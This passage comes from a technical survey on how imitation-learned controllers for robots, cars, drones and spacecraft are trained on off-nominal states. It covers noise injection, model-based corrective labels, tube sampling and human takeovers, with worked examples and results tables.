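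Zhang and colleagues revisited this comparison in 2025 with newer versions of Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. They used the half-clean, half-noisy mixture from their theorem, where the noise was a random push of fixed length σ. They trained five controllers per setting and tested each set on 100 runs. Sufficiently strong fixed noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART on Half-Cheetah and more reliably than either on Humanoid. The larger Half-Cheetah settings, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, give total variances of 0.25 and 1, below and above the 0.5 that had worked in DART's appendix.

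Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the idea behind their theorem, that even unshaped noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where the learner's mistakes would. The noise therefore does not need to imitate those mistakes, and shaping it too aggressively can leave out some important directions. DAgger has a different problem on Humanoid, where a poor early controller soon falls over and contributes little useful data.

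The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DAgger, though, because Zhang and colleagues split its demonstrations into five rounds and retrained once per round. In the DART experiments, a version of DAgger with infrequent retraining also did badly on Humanoid, while the version that retrained after every demonstration did well. Fixed noise still needed tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried several levels in each task, and on Humanoid they chose the upper limit by checking how often the noise made the expert fall.

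Their other Half-Cheetah tests support two details of the theory. At σ = 1, the disturbance changes each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the intended actions still improved performance at this level, but training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic. Mixing in clean demonstrations also helped, though their exact share mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

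### Noise and action chunks

Zhang and colleagues also tested action chunks on a simulated arm that had to hang up a tool. They separately varied how many actions each controller predicted and how many it executed before predicting again. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success considerably, while predicting further ahead without executing the extra actions had a smaller and less consistent effect. Very long chunks lowered success, since the arm moved for about a second and a half without using new observations when it executed 32 actions.

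Executing chunks had the opposite effect on Half-Cheetah, which lacks the built-in position control that stabilises many robot arms. Its performance collapsed, as the theory predicts.

Noise injection also helped the arm, but noise injection and action chunking can interfere with each other. If the expert is pushed at the third step of a 16-action chunk and corrects at the fourth, the controller has to predict that correction from the state before the push, which contains no sign of the push. The correction then looks like random variation in the label, and longer chunks contain more of this variation.

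### Errors that always point the same way

Injected noise usually changes direction from one step to the next, but a learned controller may make the same mistake for a hundred steps. Their effects can therefore differ greatly even when the individual errors are the same size.

Take a one-dimensional system in which the expert's control shrinks any deviation to 0.9 of its value at each step. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the states spread out with a standard deviation of

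$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 0.23$$

Now suppose that a controller copies the expert except that every action is 0.1 too high. Its state settles at

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9} = 1$$

That is more than four standard deviations from the centre of the noisy data, so the demonstrations would contain almost no examples of the state where the controller operates. The mismatch is smaller when the expert corrects quickly. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two figures are about 0.12 and 0.2.

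DART does not remove this problem, because it represents a constant error as zero-mean noise of the same size. Stronger noise would cover more of the gap, which may be part of why tripling the noise covariance worked in the cupboard experiment. Pushes that last for several steps would address the problem more directly, and disturbances staged by people often take this form.

### Computing corrections from a learned model

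Noise injection requires an expert who can repeat the task while something interferes. If only recordings are available, we could instead try to calculate the actions that would have corrected small deviations. *CCIL* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2023) does this with a model of how the system moves, fitted to the demonstrations alone.

The model f̂ predicts the change in state, so that the next state is approximately s + f̂(s, a). Training penalises it when a small change in the state produces too large a change in the prediction. Real systems usually behave smoothly except at contacts and other sudden events, so a smooth model should remain roughly right a short distance from the recorded path. CCIL then works backwards. It takes a recorded state s\* and a slightly altered version of the expert's action, a + Δ, and solves

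$$s + \hat f(s,\,a+\Delta) = s^*$$

for the unknown state s. The pair (s, a + Δ) becomes a new training example, meaning "from here, this action leads back to a state the expert visited". A variant keeps the expert's action unchanged and searches only for a different starting state. If the solution lies too far from the recorded state, CCIL throws it away, because the possible error of the model grows with that distance.

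We can apply the variant to the one-dimensional system from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with the expert's rule u = −0.6x. Suppose a demonstration passes through x = 0.5, where the expert's action is −0.3. Solving 1.1x − 0.3 = 0.5 gives x ≈ 0.73, so the new example pairs the state 0.73 with the action −0.3. This action leads back to 0.5, but the expert would have applied about −0.44 at 0.73 and ended up closer to zero. A corrective label can therefore be valid by CCIL's definition and still differ from the expert's action.

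Ke and colleagues checked CCIL's action labels on a simulated pendulum, whose true equations are known. The computed actions brought the pendulum to within 0.024 of the intended state on average, inside the theoretical limit of about 0.065. When they made the pendulum bounce off invisible walls at certain angles, CCIL still improved on behaviour cloning, but by less.

They also compared CCIL with plain cloning and with a simpler method that adds noise to the recorded data. These are the average scores over ten training runs on eight simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with noise in the sensors and motors during testing:

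| Task | Behaviour cloning | Noise added to data | CCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 |
| Walker | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 |
| Ant | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 |
| Half-Cheetah | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 |
| Pull a coffee mug | 3,553 | 3,073 | 4,168 |
| Press a button | 3,693 | 3,663 | 3,775 |
| Push a coffee mug | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 |
| Close a drawer | 3,247 | 4,227 | 4,145 |

CCIL's average score is higher than plain cloning's on every task, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The simpler method scores higher than CCIL on Ant, mug pushing and drawer closing, so it isn't clear that those tasks needed a model. CCIL also did better than the alternatives in simulated car racing and drone flying. None of the tests involved a real robot.

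CCIL learns from clean demonstrations alone, so the exponential lower bound for systems that are unstable without feedback still applies to it. Demonstrations that stay at x = 0 in the one-dimensional system also contain no information about how x responds to u, so a smooth model fitted to them can be badly wrong. CCIL therefore needs demonstrations that vary enough to reveal the nearby dynamics. Ke and colleagues add that returning to recorded states may not be enough to finish the task, because the controller could get stuck in a small part of the expert's route.

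### Changing the training loss instead of the data

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* presents InneR, a method that adds a term to the training loss to encourage the controller to react consistently to small changes in its input. The method adds no states or labels.

Suppose a robot is closing a coffee machine while a banana lies on the table. Moving the machine should change the robot's action, and moving the banana should not. An ordinary penalty on sensitivity would reduce both reactions. InneR looks instead at whether the controller ignores the same changes in similar situations. For a controller with n inputs and m outputs, let J be the m × n matrix that describes how the action responds to a small change in each input. InneR groups states where the controller reacts to similar inputs, averages JᵀJ within each group, and computes the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ of the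 average. The added loss is

$$\frac{\lambda_{m+1}+\dots+\lambda_n}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}$$

This is zero when all the states in the group ignore the same n − m directions of change.

For a single action that depends on the positions of the machine and the banana, J might be (1, 0.3) at one state and (1, −0.3) at a similar one. The eigenvalues of the average are then 1 and 0.09, and the loss is about 0.08. The loss is zero if J is (1, 0) at both states, but also if J is (1, 0.3) at both. InneR therefore penalises inconsistent reactions to the banana, but not consistent, mistaken ones. The penalty should help most when the controller has learned its unwanted reactions haphazardly from too little data.

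The real-arm tests used three tasks: closing a coffee maker, stacking two cubes and pushing a pot. Each method had 20 runs per task in each condition. With no irrelevant objects, InneR succeeded in 75% of runs and plain behaviour cloning in 73%. When an apple, an orange and a banana were on the table and their positions were included in the controller's input, cloning's success rate fell to 18% and InneR's to 57%. A standard penalty on overall sensitivity did worse than cloning even without the fruit.

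So on the arm, the benefit came from ignoring irrelevant inputs. There is little sign that InneR improved recovery from the robot's own errors, since better recovery would presumably have helped without the fruit as well. Results from a simulated drone are slightly more encouraging. With 700 demonstrations and only three irrelevant inputs, one type of controller landed successfully in 98.8% of runs with InneR and 88.4% without. But a smoother or more consistent reaction is not necessarily the right one, and InneR provides no information about what the expert would have done in an unrecorded state.

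It also makes training five to six and a half times slower in the point-mass tests. All the experiments used positions and velocities as input, so it is unknown whether the method can handle camera images.

### Moving the car in a driving recording

A driving log records only what the driver did from the car's actual position, so it has no steering labels for other positions. To create them for ALVINN, Pomerleau shifted the camera images and calculated new labels. This works well enough on an empty road but is less accurate when the scene contains parked cars, kerbs and other objects at different distances.

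Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided this difficulty by not using camera images as the controller's input. Other software at Waymo, the self-driving company, first turned the sensor readings into a map-like view from above, showing lanes, traffic lights and boxes for other vehicles. The network used this view to predict the car's path over the next few seconds. Moving the car in this view is easy and gives an exact result.

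A network was trained only to imitate 30 million examples of human driving, equivalent to about 60 days at the wheel. It still got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets, or hit them, when it could have steered around them. The data contained no real collisions and few examples of getting out of a bad position.

The network's input also included the car's recent motion. An expert about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to predict the stop from the slowing instead of from the sign. When it drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start slowing, so it doesn't stop. Bansal and colleagues removed the motion history from half the training examples to make the network use other cues.

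ChauffeurNet created off-nominal states by keeping the start and end of a recorded path, moving the car's position near the middle by up to half a metre along each axis, and rotating the car by up to 60 degrees. A smooth curve through the new point then brought the car back to the original path. The paper discarded curves that were too sharp to drive, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

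Some of the altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose, and added further losses so that the network would learn to avoid such events instead of copying them. For collisions, let B(x, y) be the predicted probability that the car covers a point in the drawing at some future moment, and let O(x, y) be 1 if another object is there and 0 otherwise. With a drawing of W × H points, the added loss is

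$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

This penalizes any predicted path that overlaps another vehicle, regardless of the recorded path. Other losses discourage leaving the road and encourage progress. Bansal and colleagues tested the method in simulation with parts removed and concluded that each of their changes was important. The final controller also drove a real car, including through turns and at stop signs and traffic lights.

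The constructed examples can be unrealistic. A car shifted half a metre to the side may not have the speed and recent motion of a car that drifted there through the controller's mistakes. The other vehicles also keep to their recorded movements, although a real driver might brake or move over for a car that had left its lane.

### Corrections in reconstructed streets

Newer simulators can also move the camera. They reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from recordings and render the view from wherever the car goes. The controller can therefore drive and receive images of where its own errors lead, while a program supplies corrections as in DAgger.

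Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, used this approach to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep its lane but cannot turn at junctions. They left its image-processing network unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters. The training data included:

- Human driving logs, and 70,000 copies of logged moments in which the car is up to a metre to the side or turned by a few degrees.
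- Self-correction examples from the controller's own driving. A program with access to the map draws a smooth path from the car's current position back to its proper place in the lane, taking between 2 and 3 seconds. It gives no label if the car has strayed too far or the return would be too sharp.
- Examples from the controller's own driving that have no target path. Training only penalises plans that come within 30 cm of a road edge or another vehicle, or that enter the wrong lanes.

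The test had 433 reconstructed scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays far from its route, and otherwise scores up to 1 for progress. Openpilot scored 0.377 without further training and 0.766 after training on human logs and their shifted copies. The full method scored 0.907. Gao and colleagues then removed or changed one ingredient at a time:

| Change | Effect on score | 95% interval |
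|---|---|---|
| Remove the self-correction examples | −0.117 | −0.145 to −0.089 |
| Remove the shifted copies of human driving | −0.063 | −0.091 to −0.034 |
| Remove the examples without a target path | −0.008 | Too small to distinguish from zero |
| Train on human logs from the simulated streets* | −0.071 | −0.124 to −0.017 |
| Remove the rule that limits speed behind another car | −0.150 | −0.185 to −0.116 |

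*Measured on an earlier version of the controller.

The self-correction examples made the largest difference of any training data. The shifted copies also helped, even though the data already included hundreds of thousands of states from the controller's own driving. Gao and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that the copies helped by improving coverage, since the shifts surround every recorded position while the controller's own runs include only the places where it strayed.

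The examples without a target path helped only in a version with no self-correction examples, where they raised the score by 0.111 (interval 0.070 to 0.154). Most of that gain disappeared when Gao and colleagues turned off the clearance penalty on those examples, which fits the earlier point that an off-nominal state needs a useful training signal. The comparison between the two kinds of example is not quite fair, because there were 273,000 with a target path and 41,000 without.

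Human logs are readily available, but they are poor labels for the controller's own states. If the car is a metre to the left and two seconds late, the logged actions were for a different position and for traffic that has since moved. Training longer on human logs gave the lowest prediction error among the related versions, but it caused the most additional collisions and departures from the road.

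None of the changes to the training data had much effect on collisions with vehicles in front. These occurred in 12 to 18 scenes in every version with the separate speed rule, and in 76 when Gao and colleagues removed it. The correction program never commanded the car to slow down, so the data covered errors in position but contained no examples of braking in time. The recorded traffic also did not react to the car, so it is hard to tell how the controller would interact with real drivers.

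Gao and colleagues also chose their method using the same 433 scenes, so 0.907 is probably a little too high. Stronger evidence comes from HUGSIM, another simulator with reconstructed streets, which they did not use for training or selection. The score there rose from 0.182 to 0.460.

### Returning to the road without recovery demonstrations

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. The training data contained no demonstrations of recovery and no states from the network's own driving. On roads with no other traffic, he still saw the network leave the lane or the road, steer back and continue along its route, so this recovery seems to need no off-nominal data.

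The recordings did contain some small deviations. To vary the routes, Kieto started each one with the car up to 25 cm from the centre of the lane and turned by up to 3 degrees, so the autopilot began with a slight correction. These corrections could be enough if the correct steering is roughly proportional to the deviation.

But the network also had unusual help from its input, which included points along the centre of the lane, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. When the car left the road, those points still showed where the lane was. The simulator had also drawn them into the camera images during recording. A network that had learned to steer towards the points could return to the lane from well outside the training data without having learned much about how to recover using the road itself.

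Kieto's observations can't separate these explanations because he did not count how often the car recovered or failed to, and he trained no comparison network without the starting offsets or the lane points. He proposes placing the car up to 3 metres off centre and 30 degrees off course, then comparing networks trained with no offsets, with the current small ones, and with deliberate recovery drives. Repeating that test without the lane points would show how much the recovery depends on them.

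## Spacecraft and drone controllers trained on computed optimal flights

For spacecraft and drones, the expert is often a numerical solver that can compute a good sequence of actions from almost any starting state. Off-nominal states are therefore about as easy to label as nominal ones, whereas the driving researchers had to construct corrections for positions that the human driver never occupied. Slow human reactions also don't affect the labels. Researchers can choose which states to cover, then compare the learned controller's flight with the computed one from the same start. This makes the evidence unusually easy to interpret, although solvers sometimes fail or return a suboptimal flight.

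### Optimal control and model predictive control

Optimal control is the mathematics of reaching a target at the lowest cost. In a landing problem, the state x contains the vehicle's position, velocity and mass, and the action u contains the strength and direction of its thrust. The solver looks for the actions that minimise

$$J=\int_0^{t_f} L(x,u)\,dt$$

where L is the rate of fuel use, or simply 1 if the aim is to arrive as early as possible. In the problems here, the best action depends mainly on the current state, so a network can learn it as a function from states to actions. The function is often not smooth. A fuel-optimal lander typically runs its engine at full power or not at all, so a tiny change in state can switch the right action from one to the other. This breaks the smoothness assumption in the theorems on continuous actions.

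Most space missions compute the flight plan on the ground and use an onboard controller to follow it. If something pushes the spacecraft off course, steering back to the old path can waste fuel, because the best route from the new position may be different. Model predictive control instead measures the current state, computes the best actions for the next short period, executes the first one and then repeats the process. *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023) explains that limited onboard computers and unreliable solvers have kept this method rare in space. A network trained on the solver's answers avoids the onboard optimisation, but only works in states like those in its training data.

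### Landings from outside the sampled region

Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to land a simulated quadcopter and three kinds of simulated lunar lander. Each vehicle's landing task had two versions with different objective functions, making eight problems in total. For each problem, they computed 135,000 optimal flights and took 100 state-action pairs from each flight, for a total of 13.5 million pairs per problem.

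The starting states came from a box of allowed values. The simplest spacecraft, which could point its engine in any direction instantly, started up to 200 m to either side of the landing point and between 500 and 2,000 m above it. The solver needed a good initial guess, so the sampling followed a random walk. After solving one flight, the program changed each starting value by up to 2% of its range and used the old solution as the guess for the new flight. Each walk ended after 300 flights or when it reached the edge of the box, and the program then began another elsewhere.

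These walks covered the box fairly evenly for three of the vehicles. For the fourth, a rocket that steers by tilting its engine, optimal flights were too difficult to compute from arbitrary starts. Its walks began from a perfectly vertical descent, so its starting states clustered around that case. Coverage therefore depended on which problems the solver could handle.

On every problem, the networks succeeded in 95% to 100% of 1,000 test flights that started inside the box. To succeed, a spacecraft had to arrive within 10 m of the target and 0.7 m/s of the target speed, and some vehicles also had to meet limits on their angle. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo then tested three of the controllers on flights that started in two regions outside the box. For the spacecraft, the nearer region extended the box by 100 m horizontally and 1,000 m vertically, and the farther one doubled both distances.

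| Vehicle | Success inside | Nearer region | Farther region | Average miss in farther region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 100% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.29 m |
| Simple spacecraft | 100% | 88.8% | 57.8% | 521 m |
| Spacecraft with reaction wheel | 98.3% | 57.9% | 34.9% | 9.5 m |

The simple spacecraft succeeded more often than the one with a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the vehicle, but its failures were much worse. The reaction-wheel spacecraft always came close to the target, and many of its failures were near misses. The simple spacecraft's successful flights all ended within 10 m of the target, so its failures must have missed by about 1.2 km on average to produce an overall average of 521 m. These results contradict Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo's conclusion that their networks avoid catastrophic failure far from nominal conditions.

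The networks did extrapolate well in some directions. The quadcopter could start below its landing point and climb to it, although every training flight started above it. Three of the vehicles hovered near the target after reaching it, even though the training flights ended on arrival and contained no hovering. The simple spacecraft instead swung back and forth above the target. Its perfect score inside the box did not predict this behaviour or the kilometre-wide misses.

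### Generating optimal flights backwards

Solving each flight separately is slow, and many datasets built this way contain only tens of thousands of flights. *Neural representation of a time optimal, constant acceleration rendezvous* (Izzo and Origer, 2022) used a faster method called backward generation of optimal examples.

The method relies on a theory by the mathematician Lev Pontryagin, which pairs each state variable with a second number called a costate. Roughly, the costate measures how much the remaining cost would change if that variable changed slightly. The costates determine the best action at every moment. For a spacecraft with constant thrust, for example, the best thrust direction is

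$$\hat t^* = -\frac{\lambda_v}{\lVert\lambda_v\rVert}$$

where λ_v contains the costates of the three velocity components. Pontryagin's equations also give the way the states and costates change together over time.

To plan a flight from a chosen start, the solver has to find the starting costates. It guesses them, simulates the flight, measures how far it ends from the target and adjusts the guess, often many times. Backward generation does this search only once:

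1. The solver finds one optimal flight in the usual way and records the costates at the target.
2. A program multiplies each final costate by 1 + Δ, where Δ is a small random number.
3. It adjusts one remaining constant so that the new values still satisfy Pontryagin's condition at the target.
4. It runs the equations backwards in time from the target, which produces a new flight that satisfies the optimality conditions all the way along.
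5. It records the states and actions at 100 moments of that flight, then returns to step 2.

A small example shows why no further search is needed. Suppose a cart can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction and must stop at a mark as soon as possible. Its position costate is constant. If this costate is 0.5, the cart switches from accelerating to braking 2 seconds before the end. Running the equations backwards until the cart is at rest gives the fastest trip from 4 m away, which takes 4 seconds. If we change the costate to 0.4, the switch comes 2.5 seconds before the end, and the same calculation gives the fastest trip from 6.25 m away, a distance determined by the costate rather than chosen in advance.

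The two flights are also identical for their last 2 seconds. With one second left, the cart is half a metre from the mark and moving at 1 m/s in both. Adding more flights of this kind would not show a controller what to do if the cart reached that point moving slightly too fast.

Izzo and Origer had a similar problem with a 4.62-year flight from the asteroid belt to a body in a circular orbit around the Sun. When they changed the costates by up to 0.1%, the flights were very close together near the target, so a small error could take the spacecraft outside the training data. They therefore generated half the flights with changes of up to 8%. In their experiments they found these wider flights important for successful training, but they did not make a measured comparison. The full dataset contained 200,000 flights and 20 million state-action pairs, and took less than a minute to generate on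 an ordinary desktop processor.

Izzo and Origer repeated the procedure for nine other starting points on the same orbit. Depending on the controller, the spacecraft ended up on average about 76,000 to 524,000 km from the target, with a remaining speed difference of 16 to 158 m/s. They consider errors of this size compatible with real missions. Most test flights came from a narrower bundle than the training data, so the results mainly measure accuracy within the region the training data covered. A test set as wide as the training data gave similar results.

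A flight can satisfy Pontryagin's necessary conditions for optimality without being optimal, so a solver that relies on them can produce wrong labels. Izzo and Origer found such labels in a second experiment, in which they trained a network to predict the shortest flight time from anywhere in a large part of the asteroid belt. They ran the solver 120 times from each of 4,000 starting points, and for about 20% of these points it found more than one solution. On the test set, 13 of the network's predictions differed from the labels by more than 300 days. In 6 of those cases, the network's prediction was correct and the solver had missed the faster flight.

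Expanding 3,000 training flights to 96,000 by backward generation still reduced the average prediction error by 26% in that experiment, even though every new flight was close to an existing one. But the technique works only where Pontryagin's equations can be used, and Izzo and colleagues warn that strong disturbances can push a spacecraft into states that even a large dataset doesn't cover.

### Behaviour cloning compared with reinforcement learning

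Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, tested how well controllers trained on backward-generated flights cope with disturbances. They compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error in simulation, using a score instead of an expert's examples. They tested both methods on the asteroid-belt flight, a transfer from Earth to Mars, and landings on the asteroid Psyche and the comet 67P.

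Without disturbances, the cloned controller stayed closer to the optimal asteroid-belt flight. It arrived 5 days later than the best solution, over about four and a half years, while the reinforcement-learning controller arrived 14.8 days later. Holt and colleagues then simulated 200 flights for each kind of disturbance. The table gives the percentage that reached the target with an acceptable position and speed:

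| Mission | Training | Changed start | Missed thrust | Navigation error | Thrust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | Cloning | 100 | 98.5 | 98 | 84.5 |
| Asteroid belt | Reinforcement | 100 | 93 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Earth to Mars | Cloning | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Earth to Mars | Reinforcement | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 87 |
| Psyche | Cloning | 22 | 64.5 | 82 | 0 |
| Psyche | Reinforcement | 100 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
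| Comet 67P | Cloning | 100 | 19 | 0 | 100 |
| Comet 67P | Reinforcement | 100 | 96 | 74.5 | 100 |

Some of these failures may have little to do with the disturbances. Even on the undisturbed Mars flight, the cloned controller arrived at 1,501 m/s relative to the planet, above the limit of 1,000 m/s. But disturbances did cause additional problems, since judged by position alone, the controller succeeded in only 20.5% of flights with changed starts and 0.5% of flights with thrust errors. The comet results are harder to interpret, because the cloned controller missed the target by 102 m on the undisturbed flight, against a tolerance of 5 m, yet reportedly succeeded in every flight with a changed start.

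The two methods also had very different coverage. Reinforcement learning trained on many disturbed flights because it used random starts and random variations in the actions, while the cloned controllers learned only from optimal flights. In the Mars dataset, every flight arrived at the same time and place, so the data contained no examples of aiming for Mars's position on another date. At the comet, navigation errors pushed the spacecraft well outside the region the training flights covered. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement learning itself. Holt and colleagues suggest that adding more flights to the expert data could improve the cloned controllers.

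Reinforcement learning also found a route to the comet that used slightly less fuel than the solver's. It made half a revolution around the comet, while the solver's made one and a half. A controller cloned from the solver's route would have had no examples of the other route, even if its training data had included many small variations.

### Sampling the states that disturbances can reach

Backward generation spreads the data by changing costates, which have no direct connection to gusts or engine faults. In *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead assumed a limit on the disturbances and calculated where those disturbances could push a drone.

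Their expert is a robust form of model predictive control. It plans a path x̄ and actions ū, then corrects any deviation with a fixed feedback matrix K:

$$u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x)$$

The tube is a region around the planned path that the drone can't leave as long as the disturbances stay within their limit. Suppose the drone's motion follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where w is the disturbance. The cross-section Z of the tube must then satisfy

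$$(A+BK)e+w\in Z\quad\text{for every deviation } e\in Z \text{ and every allowed } w$$

We can calculate the tube for the one-dimensional system used earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with K = −0.6 and disturbances of at most 0.1. A deviation halves at each step and then grows by at most 0.1, so it never exceeds 0.2 if it starts below that. At each step of a demonstration, we can add the state x̄ + 0.2 with the action ū − 0.12, and the state x̄ − 0.2 with the action ū + 0.12. Each label requires one multiplication and no new flight.

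A constant push of 0.1 would also hold the system at the edge of this tube, so tube sampling covers the persistent errors that independent noise tends to miss.

The drone's state consisted of eight numbers describing its position, velocity and tilt. Tagliabue and colleagues approximated the tube with an eight-dimensional box and tried two ways of sampling it. Sampling every corner gave 256 extra states for each recorded moment, and sampling the centre of each face gave 16.

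They trained controllers to fly a 7-second figure of eight in simulation, then tested them with sideways, upward or downward forces of 25% to 30% of the drone's weight. They compared their method with DAgger and with domain randomisation, which applies random disturbances or changes to the physics during data collection. The tube results in this table use the face centres:

| Training method | Success with disturbances | Demonstrations needed to first reach 100% |
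|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Under 1% | Did not reach it |
| DAgger | 98% | 7 |
| Cloning with domain randomisation | 95% | 14 |
| DAgger with domain randomisation | 100% | 10 |
| Cloning with tube samples | 100% | 1 |
| DAgger with tube samples | 100% | 1 |

DAgger with domain randomisation eventually reached the same success rate, so tube sampling's main advantage was needing fewer demonstrations. This matters most when each demonstration requires a real flight or a simulation that takes a lot of computation. In a second test, where only the simulated air resistance was wrong, plain behaviour cloning also reached 100% success after six demonstrations.

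Adding more states from the tube did not always help. With behaviour cloning, the controller's tracking cost differed from the expert's by 25.6% when the data included the corners, compared with 4.2% for the face centres. Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the small network could not fit that much extra data, or that the corner samples made training harder. In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023), Tagliabue and How report that training took 114 seconds with the corners, 3.8 seconds with the face centres and 10.8 seconds for DAgger with domain randomisation.

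### From simulated wind to real drone flights

A controller trained on one simulated demonstration kept a real drone stable while a leaf blower pushed it away from its hovering position. Another controller flew a figure of eight at up to 3.4 m/s with three leaf blowers along the route. Tagliabue and How also recorded a single demonstration on the real drone, a one-metre move along each axis in still air. The controller trained on it repeated the move and stayed stable when they added wind.

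Tagliabue and How then extended the method to a full 360-degree flip, where a linear model of the drone no longer works. The expert's feedback now comes from solving another optimisation problem, which would be too slow to repeat for every extra state. They solved it once at each recorded moment and calculated how the answer would change with a small change in state. This sensitivity, K_t, gives approximate actions for nearby states:

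$$u^+ \approx \bar u_t+K_t(x^+-\bar x_t)$$

The error in this approximation can grow with the square of the distance from the recorded state, so labels near the edge of a wide tube are less accurate. To reduce the effect, Tagliabue and How trained first on the extra states, then discarded them and continued training on new demonstrations.

In simulation, controllers trained on one demonstration with tube samples completed every flip, with or without disturbances. DAgger with domain randomisation needed about 60 demonstrations to succeed every time without disturbances, and after 100 it succeeded in 97% of disturbed flights. The later training without extra states brought the tube-trained controllers much closer to the expert's performance, but one version's success rate under disturbance fell from 100% to 97%, possibly because it lost some of what it had learned about off-nominal states.

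The controller for the real flip was trained for about 100 seconds on two simulated demonstrations. In all five attempts, the drone completed the full rotation in about half a second and landed at the intended place. These flights show that the controller can tolerate real errors in the model of the drone, but they don't isolate the contribution of the tube samples, because Tagliabue and How compared the training methods only in simulation.

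### Using failures and learned flights to choose new data

A fixed sampling region can include many states that the controller already handles well and miss the few where it fails. Random testing can miss those states too. If a controller fails from one in a thousand possible starting states, a test of 1,000 random starting states has a 37% chance of finding no failure.

Counterexample retraining deliberately searches for flights on which the controller fails. An optimisation program varies the starting state or the disturbances to make the controller perform as badly as possible, for example by maximising the craft's distance from the landing point. When the program finds a failed flight, the solver computes the correct actions for states along it, and the controller is retrained with these examples included. The cycle repeats until the search finds no more failures, but this doesn't prove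 that the controller is safe unless the search method can rule out failures throughout the region.

Progressive optimal path sampling instead collects training data in stages, from states the controller reaches on its ordinary flights. It begins with optimal flights from a set of starting states. A controller trained on these flies from the same starts for a short time, and the solver computes the optimal remainder of the flight from each state it reaches. After training on the new flights, the next controller flies a little further before the solver takes over. This continues until the training data covers states that the controller reaches throughout the flight.

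The method resembles DAgger, but the solver supplies the whole remaining flight instead of a single action. Extending the flights gradually also limits how far the early controllers can drift.

Both schemes require the solver to start from a particular state, so backward generation can't supply the new flights directly. They add solver runs to each round of training, which Izzo and colleagues say is a common criticism of DAgger-style methods for spacecraft. Both schemes can also reinforce a bad route if the solver finds a flight that is only locally optimal.

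### Why these methods are hard to extend to other robots

The states of the spacecraft and drones had between 4 and 10 variables. Covering a region evenly becomes much harder as variables are added. With ten values for each variable, there are 10,000 combinations for four variables and 10 billion for ten. Sampling the centre of each face of a tube requires only two states per variable at each moment, so the 376-dimensional Humanoid used in the noise-injection experiments would need 752. But each of these samples changes only one variable, so they include no examples of several deviations occurring together.

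The solver also needs equations for the vehicle's motion. These are fairly accurate for a spacecraft in empty space, but less accurate for sloshing fuel or the gravity of an irregular, unvisited asteroid. A robot folding clothes would need a model of the cloth, the contact forces and the friction in its gripper. If the model is wrong, the solver can produce millions of consistent labels that are wrong for the real machine.

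The tube also depends on the assumed size of the disturbances. In the one-dimensional example, a constant push of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would move the system to 0.4, twice as far from the planned path as any training state. Tagliabue and How limited disturbances to 30% of the drone's weight and estimated the tube from simulations, so neither the calculation nor the samples guarantee safety in stronger wind.

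These controllers received numerical estimates of position and velocity from other systems. For a controller that uses camera images, the researchers would also have to generate the view from every added state. A solver can't compute a useful action for a dropped cup or a misplaced object until someone has described that situation in its model.

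## Real-robot experiments with human corrections and deliberate disturbances

A person can show a robot how to pick up a dropped cup without writing any equations, but it is hard to get the robot into that situation while someone is ready to act. On real robots, researchers mostly do this by letting a partly trained controller make mistakes and having a person take over.

HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, keeps DAgger's cycle of running the controller, adding labels and retraining, but records labels only while the expert is in control. The expert watches the controller run, takes over when it seems to be getting into trouble, brings the machine back to safety and returns control. The expert can therefore feel the effect of every action that becomes a label. But the method only suits tasks where a person can notice danger and react in time.

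Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each method started with 10,000 labelled examples and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the real-car test, each controller drove roughly a kilometre among simulated obstacles. Behaviour cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to establish a difference. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster, and DAgger became less stable in later rounds as the human driver's share of control shrank.

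The timing of a takeover is also informative. Kelly and colleagues trained several copies of the controller and recorded how much the copies disagreed whenever the driver stepped in, then used the later values to set a threshold. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started above that threshold as when it started below it. Spencer and colleagues treat the controller's behaviour as good enough while the driver leaves it alone, and as bad just before the driver steps in. Their car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, uses a cruder version that reduces the training weight to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

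### When the person takes over, and how well

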